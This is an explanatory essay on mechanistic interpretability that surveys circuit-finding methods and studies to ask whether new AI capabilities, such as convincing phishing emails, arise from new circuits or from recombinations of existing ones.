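# Do new dangerous capabilities in AI models come from new circuits or from recombined ones?

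## Capabilities, circuits and how circuits are found

Large language models are neural networks that learn to write by predicting text, and newer ones have abilities that older ones lacked. Some of these are dangerous, such as the ability to write phishing emails, which appear to come from a bank or an employer and try to get the reader to hand over a password or send money. Suppose one model writes clumsy scam emails that nobody would fall for, and its successor writes emails that people act on. The two networks differ internally, but the emails alone don't show how. The successor may contain mechanisms that the earlier model lacked, or it may use much the same mechanisms in a new way. Perhaps the earlier model could already imitate a bank's tone and express urgency, and the later one merely combines the two at the right moment.

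A model's design doesn't show whether a capability comes from new or recombined circuits, because developers design only the training process, through which the network learns its own mechanisms. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all cases developers do not understand these mechanisms. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work them out, and most of the evidence on this question comes from its methods.

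### Inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The residual stream is the running list of numbers at each token position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as a shared communication channel. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head might carry the name of a company from the first line of an email to the place where the signature begins. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks work within one position. Each block consists of thousands of neurons, and each neuron computes a single number from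 the current contents of the stream, then adds a fixed pattern back in proportion to that number. Both heads and blocks add to the stream instead of overwriting it, so a part in a late layer can use the output of any part in an earlier one. An existing part can therefore start using the output of another without a new connection between them.

A model's activations are the numbers that change from prompt to prompt. Its parameters, often many billions of them, stay fixed after training. Pretraining produces a base model by having the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller collection of text chosen for a purpose, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person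 or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can compare to see how a capability develops.

None of these stages normally adds a head or a neuron. A model has as many of them on the last day of training as on the first, so whatever is new in it must consist of new parameter values in old hardware. (A larger successor model does start out with more.)

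### What a model can do and what it will do

A capability is a task that a model can do reliably when someone prompts it or sets it up well, whether or not the model normally does it. For example, in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that a small 18-layer model did addition much better when the characters "calc:" came before the sum. The prefix didn't change the network, so testing only the bare sum would have underestimated the model's capability.

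Refusals cause the same problem on a larger scale. A model that declines to write a phishing message may still be able to write one. Even training meant to delete knowledge can leave it in place. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models that had gone through "unlearning" of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. So if a model starts to write good phishing messages after a round of training, we can't tell from the messages alone whether it gained a capability or only stopped refusing.

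An emergent capability is one that is absent or near zero in smaller or earlier models and present in larger or later ones, often after a sharp rise. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, repeat a standard example, three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion parameters gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. Researchers dispute how sudden such rises are. Krakauer and colleagues argue separately that the word "emergence" should apply only where success comes with new and more compact representations inside the network. That definition would assume part of the answer to the question of what changes inside the model. The definition by performance leaves the cause open, since a jump from 8% to 80% could come from new circuits or from existing ones combined in new ways.

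### Components, features and circuits

A component is a part of the network's architecture, such as an attention head, an MLP block or a single neuron. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that represents something recognisable, such as urgency or a city's name. Components and features do not always match one to one, and many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers have therefore trained separate networks to re-express a model's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

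That detour may be less necessary than researchers supposed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the stream instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposing as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is less sure. He worries that a neuron with a harmless function could do something quite different in combination with another, according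 to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. This doubt is especially important for dangerous capabilities, because the recombination explanation is a claim about what harmless parts do together.

A circuit is a set of components or features, together with the connections between them, that causes a given behaviour. Finding one requires intervening in the network, because a part can be active during a task without contributing to it.

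### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is the crudest intervention. The experimenter switches off a component by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and sees what behaviour disappears.

Ablation results can be hard to interpret because one activation carries many kinds of information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that the statement concerns a location, and which landmark it is. An ablation that removes any of this information may stop the model from answering "Rome", and the experimenter will not know which information mattered.

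Activation patching is more selective, replacing an internal value in one run with the value from another. The experimenter picks a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", that differs only in the respect under study. The experimenter runs the model on each prompt and stores the activations, then reruns it on one of the prompts with a single component's value swapped in from the other prompt's run.

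In this example, which uses invented probabilities, the clean prompt is "Your account closes tonight, so please reply" and the corrupted prompt is "Your account closes eventually, so please reply". The experimenter measures the probability that the next word is "immediately".

| Run (all figures invented) | Probability of "immediately" |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.70 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0.10 |
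| Corrupted prompt, head A's output from the clean run | 0.55 |
| Corrupted prompt, head B's output from the clean run | 0.12 |
| Clean prompt, head A's output from the corrupted run | 0.40 |

The gap between the two prompts is 0.60. Restoring head A closes 0.45 of it, or 75%, while restoring head B closes about 3%, so head A evidently carries the information that the deadline is near. But removing head A's contribution from the clean run reduces the behaviour by only 0.30, half the gap. Head A is sufficient to restore most of the behaviour but not strictly necessary for it, so some other part of the model must be able to carry the same information.

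Heimersheim and Nanda describe how real networks can contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. In one study they cite, backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect. An experimenter who relied on ablation would see only the remaining 30% and might mistake an important head for a minor one.

A component can also be necessary without being sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head alone does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, yet corrupting the head in the clean run breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, even though the neuron did none of the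 copying, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier step. A capability that depends on several old parts at once would work the same way, so a search that restored one early part at a time could miss all of them. To test a connection between components rather than a single component, researchers use path patching, which changes a component's output only as one chosen later component receives it.

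Whole circuits can also be called sufficient or necessary. A circuit is sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour alone. Researchers usually test this by overwriting everything outside the circuit with values from the corrupted run and checking whether the prediction barely changes. *MechRL* (2026) scores the result on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score of an empty circuit. A circuit is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. Removing almost any part of a network harms it a little, so Li and Subramani compare the damage from removing the circuit with the damage from removing a random set of parts of the same number and type.

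Published circuits often fail at least one of these tests. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied strict tests of sufficiency, necessity and minimality (the absence of superfluous connections) to six of them. The two circuits that people had built into a network by hand passed all three tests. The four that researchers had discovered in trained models all failed sufficiency. One of these, which continues repeated text, passed the other two tests, another passed only minimality, and two failed all three. The four are therefore approximations, some of them rough, though Shi and colleagues add that they were still far from random pieces of the network.

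### Faster estimates

Exact patching needs a separate run for every part, and a model's graph of connections is large. Gradient-based methods estimate all the effects together. The gradient measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in a given activation, and the estimate multiplies it by the actual difference between the two runs:

effect of a patch ≈ (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient

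*Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this takes a small constant number of passes instead of one run per connection. However, it assumes that the network responds linearly between the two values, which it does not. A common refinement averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, and careful researchers then confirm the best candidates with exact patching.

Li and Subramani ran two such estimators on the same tasks in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models, all for one copying task, which is to predict "D" after "A B C D", some other text and then "A B C". They varied how common the tokens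 were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different wiring, but connections found with one sort of token also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Differences between the circuit diagrams of an old model and a new one are therefore not enough to establish a new mechanism. Researchers would also have to show that each circuit fails at what the other does.

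### Attribution graphs

Patching heads and blocks shows more about where a computation happens than about what it is. Attribution graphs, the method of Ameisen and colleagues, trace the steps in terms of features. They first train a replacement model, in which a large set of learned features replaces the MLP neurons and imitates their output. For a given prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model, hold them fixed, and add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, so every arrow in the graph has a definite size. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

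Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". There is also a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that skips the Texas step. A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the real one. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they swapped in California features from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". These results suggest that the model combines two pieces of knowledge, that Dallas is in Texas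 and that Austin is the capital of Texas. A graph of a finished model cannot show when in training the link between them arose.

The method leaves large parts of a model's computation unexplained. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph doesn't show why a head attends where it does, and on a multiple-choice question that can be all of the interesting computation. Ameisen and colleagues also tried the method on a scrambled request for password-stealing malware, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace where the refusal came from.

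Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, and even those successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Reading a network's weights directly, as one reads a program, is a more distant goal. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) are working on the obstacles to it in a one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

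## What counts as a new circuit and what counts as recombination

"New circuit" has two meanings, so even complete circuit diagrams of an earlier and a later model would not settle where the later model's ability came from. A circuit is new as a whole if training joins two old parts that never used to interact, even though neither part is new. It is new in a stronger sense if training produces a part that computes something nothing in the earlier model computed. Only the stronger sense conflicts with recombination, so the two models have to be compared part by part.

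### Six kinds of change

The table lists six changes that could give a model a new capability. The examples are invented and involve a model that wrote clumsy scam emails and a successor whose emails people act on.

| Change | Meaning | Example | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| New part | A component or feature computes something that nothing in the earlier model computed | A feature tracks which of the reader's doubts the email has not yet answered | New circuit |
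| Copied part | The network learns a function it already had again, at another place | Facts about a bank's services, once only in early layers, appear in late layers too | Disputed |
| Stronger part | An existing part does the same job more accurately | The feature for a bank's tone stops responding to insurers | Disputed |
| New connection | Existing parts feed one another in a way they did not before | The urgency features start to influence the choice of greeting | Recombination |
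| Changed trigger | An existing circuit becomes active where it used to stay silent | The circuit for persuasive sales letters becomes active on requests for scams | Recombination |
| Chaining through text | The model uses existing skills one after another through written output or tools | The model lists facts about the target, then writes the email from the list | Recombination |

Because of the residual stream, training can form a new connection in this sense without new wiring. It only has to adjust parameters until a later part of the model responds to a pattern that it didn't respond to before.

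A changed trigger adds a capability only if no reasonable prompt could activate the circuit before the change. Chaining through text must be started, whether by a user's instructions, the software around the model, or a changed trigger that makes the model write out its steps by default.

Copied and stronger parts don't clearly count as either new or recombined. A copy is new if a "part" means a piece of machinery, because training had to build it and the capability may fail without it. But if a "part" means a function, the earlier model could already compute it, so the copy is not new. For stronger parts, the answer depends on how much they improved. A feature that tells banks from insurers 95% of the time does the same job as an earlier one that was right 80% of the time. But if the earlier feature was right 51% of the time, when guessing gives 50%, it is hard to say it did the job at all.

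Whether a capability counts as a new circuit or a recombination also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Nearly every part of a model is new since the first minutes of training, but almost none is new since yesterday's checkpoint. When a company trains a successor from scratch, no individual head or neuron carries over, so an "existing part" can only mean one with the same function as a part of the old model.

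### The induction head

The standard example of a circuit built from simpler operations is the induction head, which continues repeated text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose an email mentions "Harlow Bank" near the top, and "Harlow" appears again further down. The model should then predict "Bank" as the next word, even if this bank never appeared in its training data.

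An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. It then copies information from the positions whose keys match. Two heads in different layers do the work:

1. At the first "Bank", a previous-token head in an early layer looks one position back and adds to the residual stream the information that "Harlow" came before.
2. At the second "Harlow", the induction head in a later layer forms a query for positions that follow a "Harlow".
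3. The key at "Bank" matches, because it includes what the previous-token head added there.
4. The induction head copies "Bank" to the current position, which makes "Bank" more probable as the next token.

An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this. A head in the first layer computes its match from the two tokens alone, and nothing in the token "Bank" indicates that "Harlow" came before it. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture so that each head could mix the preceding position's key into the current one:

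new key at position *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j* − 1)

Training sets the mixing weight *s*, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. In-context learning here means predicting later tokens better by using the text before them. The result suggests that access to the preceding token was the main thing the one-layer models lacked.

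Induction heads formed abruptly. Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 models and measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) and then stayed there. The heads appeared in the same window, which for the large models came 1–2% of the way through training. Switching them off in small models without MLP blocks removed almost all in-context learning. For the large models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence linking the heads to in-context learning was mainly that the two changes happened at the same time.

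Later work supports the view that the induction circuit is a composite. Kendiukhov (2025) reports in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that previous-token heads develop before induction heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024) held chosen activations fixed throughout training and identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. The change in parameters can also be simple. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of parameter space for a minimal task and a modified architecture. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the head's emergence.

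Whether an induction head is new depends on whether we count heads or operations. Suppose the baseline is a checkpoint that already has a previous-token head. Nothing in that model continues arbitrary repeated sequences, so the induction head is new if we count heads. If we count operations, the circuit looks one step back, matches and copies. An attention head can do each of these without the others, so by this count training added a new connection.

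### Two-hop recall and the order of layers

Two-hop recall, which chains two facts, is closer to what people usually mean by recombination. In the example of Dallas, Texas and Austin, Lindsey and colleagues found that suppressing the Dallas features hardly affected the features that prepare the model to name a capital, and suppressing the features for the word "capital" hardly affected the Texas features. We would expect this if the circuit joined two independent parts through a connection. Replacing the Texas features with California features worked because the connection isn't specific to Texas, although features for places that are not US states sometimes had to be added at greater strength.

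An earlier model might have stored both facts and still been unable to answer. A new connection might be enough to fix this, but the model might also need a copy of an existing part, because its layers run in a fixed order.

A model produces each token in a single forward pass, which normally runs every layer once, from first to last. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives the example of a model that stores the performer of "Imagine" in its 20th layer and a fact about John Lennon in its 10th. By the time the 20th layer has produced "John Lennon", the 10th has already run. The model therefore cannot chain the two facts within that pass unless it learns the fact about Lennon again in a later layer, or the fact about the song in an earlier one.

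Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, calculated how much information a model must store to answer questions like "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" The model could use one lookup function *f* twice, use two copies of it in different layers, or memorise the answer to every such question in a table *h*. With *N* people and *R* relations, each stored answer takes log₂ *N* bits. The figures below are for 1,000 people and 17 relations, and exclude the bits needed to store the names.

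| Method | Answer computed as | Storage | Bits | Which questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function, reused | *f*(*f*(Bob, mother), boss) | *N* × *R* × log₂ *N* | about 170,000 | Any whose two facts the model has learned |
| Two copies | *f*₂(*f*₁(Bob, mother), boss) | 2 × *N* × *R* × log₂ *N* | about 340,000 | Any whose facts have each appeared in the same position in a two-hop question |
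| Memorised table | *h*(Bob, mother, boss) | *N* × *R*² × log₂ *N* | about 2.9 million | Only those in the training data |

Johnston and colleagues then trained small models, of 250,000 to 15 million parameters, on questions about invented people. When the models had to answer immediately, the amount of information they stored best matched two copies of the facts. That estimate assumes a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, which their single-fact models did not quite reach. The models' errors are stronger evidence for two copies. The models could answer questions they had never seen, but they failed when a fact they needed had never appeared in the same position in a two-hop question during training, even though they had learned that fact from a single-fact question.

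Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced this failure to particular layers. Their eight-layer model worked out the intermediate answer by about layer 5, but for facts it had practised only on their own, its upper layers had learned only to convert a finished answer into output. They tried two repairs. The first trained the upper layers on the missing facts, with no two-hop examples. This improved the failing cases substantially, and it amounts to giving the model a second copy of a part it already had. The second made the upper four layers share parameters with the lower four, so that the model in effect ran the same layers twice. The model then generalised across all the test sets without a second copy.

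Pretrained language models show signs of the same limit. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) fed a representation from a late layer back into an earlier one, which often let the model extract the right answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* used fine-tuning to force the first fact into earlier layers than the second, but the model still failed to combine them, so it must also have lacked a connection between them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a related failure when all the facts are in the prompt. The prompt contained three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, followed by a question. No model reliably beat guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training.

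Frontier models do better. In tests that Redwood Research published in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without writing any steps, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. How they do it is less clear. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) challenges the view that a model finishes one hop before it starts the next, and describes a more probabilistic process in which information about several hops can be present at the same position. That makes each hop harder to locate, but an ordinary layer still cannot use a result that only a later layer produces.

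Some newer designs relax the limit. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI built part of its Astra model as a looped network, which sends tokens through the same block of layers several times. A fact stored in that block is available again on the next loop, so a composition that would need a copied part in an ordinary network may need only a new connection in a looped one.

Writing out the steps removes the limit in ordinary networks too. Once a model has written "Bob's mother is Carol", those words enter again at the first layer, and the model can look up Carol's boss using the same stored facts it used for Bob's mother. In experiments by Johnston and colleagues, models that wrote the intermediate answer seemed to store each fact only once.

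A model still has to choose the right skills, though. Liu, Xu and colleagues (*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, 2025) gave 12 open models examples of two simple tasks, such as replacing words with their opposites and swapping their order, along with examples of the two tasks combined. Adding more examples of the simple tasks generally made the models worse at the combination, because they often did only one of the two. Examples with the intermediate step written out did not reliably help. A model can therefore have both skills and room to write out its steps, but still not use the skills in sequence until something changes what triggers them.

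### Compositions with no visible middle step

A task with two steps on paper may be a single step inside the network. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested 18 tasks of the form *g*(*f*(*x*)), such as finding the birth year, *g*(*f*(*x*)), of the director, *f*(*x*), of a film, *x*. When Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters could do each step separately, it still failed at the combination in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. On a set of four tasks, this failure rate fell in the Llama 3 family from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. Reasoning models, which write out steps before answering, did better than comparable models that don't. OpenAI's o4-mini failed in 18% of cases and GPT-4o in 49%.

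Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined the successes. They converted the residual stream at each layer into words, as if that layer were the last, and looked for the intermediate answer. When the 3-billion-parameter model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", they could expect to see "authentic" before "auténtico". When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director before the year. Most individual cases clearly either had an intermediate answer or didn't, and whether one appeared was only weakly related to how well the model did a task.

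How the model represented the inputs and answers was the better predictor of how often the middle step appeared. For some tasks, adding the same list of numbers to any input's embedding (the list that represents the input as it enters the first layer) gives a result close to the representation of the answer. The better this worked for a task, the less often the middle step appeared, and this relationship explained about 65% of the variation between tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that pretraining turns some mappings into primitives, which the model applies directly, and that the model composes steps only where it has no good primitive.

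If they are right, a capability that looks like recombination can depend on a new part of the network. A model that learned to go straight from a film to its director's year of birth would have gained a new mapping, even if it already knew who directed each film and when each director was born. However, a step that researchers cannot find may still exist. Johnston and colleagues failed to recover the intermediate person even from models whose errors and storage both indicated composition. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method and with an intervention, which strengthens their case, but they accept that such methods reveal only part of what a model represents. They also looked inside only fairly small models, of 3 to 13 billion parameters.

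### A memorising model and a courier head

Suppose that an earlier model knows all the individual facts about a group of people, and that its successor has also memorised the answer to every two-hop question about them. On these questions, the successor behaves exactly like a model that composes the individual facts. But its table of memorised answers is a new part, because nothing in the earlier model went straight from a person and two relations to an answer. Unlike a model that composes, the successor could still answer the two-hop questions if we ablated the individual facts, and it could not answer two-hop questions about a new person if we taught it about them one fact at a time.

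Johnston and colleagues deliberately produced something close to this. They cut the number of relations from 17 to 4, so that memorising a two-hop answer reduced the training error more than learning a single fact. Some small models used their limited capacity to memorise two-hop answers, barely learned the single facts, and failed on every question left out of training. In phishing, the equivalent would be a model that had memorised a finished email for every bank and every pretext.

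Suppose that the successor differs from the earlier model in one attention head, which used to do nothing and now carries the output of one old part to a position where another old part can use it. It seems more sensible to call this head a new connection than a new part, because it passes on a result without computing anything further from it. Attention heads are also the only components that move information between positions, so if we counted every such head as a new part, as a count of components would, an idle head could never supply a connection without being a new part. The previous-token head is another head of this kind, since it carries the identity of one token to the next position.

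The classification can change if the head passes on urgency only when the reader seems to hesitate, because it then needs information about hesitation. If an old feature supplies that information, the change is still recombination. If nothing in the earlier model detected hesitation, the detector is a new part, even if it is in the same head that passes on urgency.

### A criterion based on description length

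These cases suggest a general rule: a part is new if describing the later model from the earlier model's parts requires adding it. The description has to reproduce the later model's internal workings to some chosen accuracy, because a list of its answers would not distinguish composition from memorisation. We can then compare two descriptions. One only rearranges old parts, and the other also defines an extra part from scratch. The extra part is new if

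bits to define the part + bits to arrange it with the old parts < bits to arrange the old parts alone

If no arrangement of old parts would work, the right-hand side is infinite, so the extra part is certainly new. A part that only carries outputs between other parts is not new, because defining it takes about as many bits as specifying which output goes where. If specifying the corrections to an old part takes fewer bits than defining a replacement from scratch, the result is the same part made stronger. Otherwise, it is a new part.

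The criterion cannot settle every case, because the result depends on how a description may use an old part. The table shows roughly how many extra bits it would take to describe two possible successors to the earlier model that stores every fact about 1,000 people once.

| What the description may do with old parts | Successor with a second copy of the facts | Successor with a table of all two-hop answers |
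|---|---|---|
| Connect them where they are | 170,000 | 2.9 million |
| Connect them, or copy them whole to other layers | A short instruction | 2.9 million |
| Connect them, copy them, or run them and store the results | A short instruction | A short instruction |

If a description may only connect existing parts where they are, the second copy and the table both count as new. Johnston and colleagues use a similar measure. They count the information a transformer itself has to store, which includes every copy because each one takes up parameters. If a description may run old parts and store the results, neither counts as new, because "apply the old lookup twice to every question and write down the answers" specifies the whole table. The intermediate rule, which allows copying parts but not running them, fits the ordinary judgement that a memorising model has gained something and a model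 with a duplicate has gained rather little. That fit is a reason to prefer the rule for this purpose, but it is not a finding about networks.

### Is the question ill-posed?

The choice of unit creates the same difficulty. The induction head is a new part if we count heads and a new connection if we count operations. Features are also hard to count, since Lindsey and colleagues themselves call the notion of a feature fuzzy. A single head can also have more than one function. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that continued repeated random text and also matched words across English, French and German. If such a head copied text before it could translate, we could describe the translation as an old part with a changed trigger or as a new function in an old head.

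This gives a sceptic a serious objection. Every network consists of additions, multiplications and a few other fixed operations, so if those are the parts, every capability is a recombination. If we instead treat the whole network as a single part, any training makes a new one. The measurements don't determine which grain to use between these extremes. Methods that split a network's parameters into simpler pieces might supply a more natural unit, but researchers would still have to decide what counts as simple. Two people could therefore know every fact about both models and still disagree about whether the later one had a new part, in which case their disagreement would seem to be about words.

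The objection shows that the question is incomplete without a unit and a baseline. Once we fix these, different answers lead to different predictions. The reused function, the two copies and the memorised table give identical answers on familiar questions, but they fail on different unfamiliar ones and respond differently when we ablate the original facts. Zhang and colleagues relied on such differences. They diagnosed a missing function in the upper layers and predicted that putting it there would help, and it did.

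For a dangerous capability, the best unit is one that we can look for in the earlier model and switch off in the later one. At present that mostly means attention heads, neurons and features. For example, if we learn that a phishing capability joins a feature for urgency to a feature for a bank's tone, we can look for both in earlier models, and we should expect that switching either off will damage harmless writing too. Knowing only that the capability consists of multiplications would not help us predict when it will appear or work out how to remove it.

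## How much different tasks share components

If a dangerous capability is a recombination, its components already serve other purposes. Researchers can look for such sharing in a single finished model by finding the circuits for several tasks and counting the components they have in common. High counts would be some evidence for recombination. If tasks that seem unrelated share most of their circuits, the next task a model learns, such as writing phishing emails that work, will probably share most of its circuit with tasks the model could already do.

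A high count of shared components supports the argument for recombination only under three conditions. The overlap must exceed what chance and the counting method would produce. A component that appears in two circuits must do the same job in both. The new task must also resemble the tasks that researchers have tested.

### Two tasks in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. In the name task, a text mentions Matthew and Robert and then continues "Robert gave a ring to", and the model should answer "Matthew". In the colour task, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks what colour the pencil is. (A solved example comes first, so that the model knows to answer with a colour.)

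Path patching showed how the model does each task. In the name task, some heads detect that "Robert" appears twice. Inhibition heads then steer later heads, called mover heads, away from "Robert", and the mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. In the colour task, mostly the same heads detect that "pencil" appears twice. Content-gatherer heads then steer the mover heads towards the pencil's colour, and the mover heads copy it.

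The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads, and 25 of these (78%) were in both. Three inhibition heads and a head that lowers the probability of the repeated name were used only in the name task. The three content-gatherer heads were used only in the colour task.

GPT-2 Medium always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but it chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that the colour circuit behaved more like the name circuit, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. They added no parts and did no further training, so the improvement came purely from recombination. The network evidently contained the parts for a much better method, but training had not combined them. The researchers did that by hand,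 knowing what the heads ought to do.

The 78% figure covers only attention heads, because the comparison left out the MLP blocks. It also comes from two tasks that the researchers expected to need similar processes. They note that the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to complete a span of years with a later year shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the model's name circuit.

### Overlap expected by chance

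The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. The 25 shared heads out of 32 give an index of 0.78.

Random circuits overlap a little too. Suppose a model has 1,000 components and we pick two random sets of 100. Each component in one set has a 10% chance of being in the other, so the sets share about 10 components. Together they contain 100 + 100 − 10 = 190, which gives an index of 10/190, or about 0.05. For random sets that contain fractions *p* and *q* of all the components, the general formula is

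J ≈ *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

Larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random circuits that each include 30% of a model's components would have an index of 0.18. Random circuits as large as the name and colour circuits would share about two of GPT-2 Medium's 384 attention heads, an index of 0.04, so chance clearly doesn't explain the actual index of 0.78.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani tested sharing on a wider range of tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, the name task, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science exam questions. They used five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its examples. They repeated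 the analysis with individual MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks.

They measured two things besides overlap. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the circuit for the whole task. The specificity gap compares the damage from two kinds of ablation:

specificity gap = accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits

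The table gives the results for two gradient-based methods of finding circuits, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching).

| Units and method | Median reuse within a task | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

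Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, more than ten times the chance level. This is weaker support for the argument from overlap than it looks, because ablating a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage than ablating another task's circuit. The shared components were important for every task, so identifying them reveals little about how the model does any one task.

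Most of the shared components were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks. Each example's circuit is limited to 24 components, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them were MLP blocks, so nearly every MLP block was in every circuit. If the circuits for two tasks each contained 23 of the 26 blocks, chosen at random, they would share about 20 of the nearly 26 blocks found in either circuit, an index of 0.79. In the two Gemma models, the circuits for two tasks shared 19 to 21 of the 24 to 27 components found in either circuit. A general preference for MLP blocks could therefore account for nearly all of this overlap. The overlap was lower in the Llama and Qwen models, where the circuits contained more attention heads.

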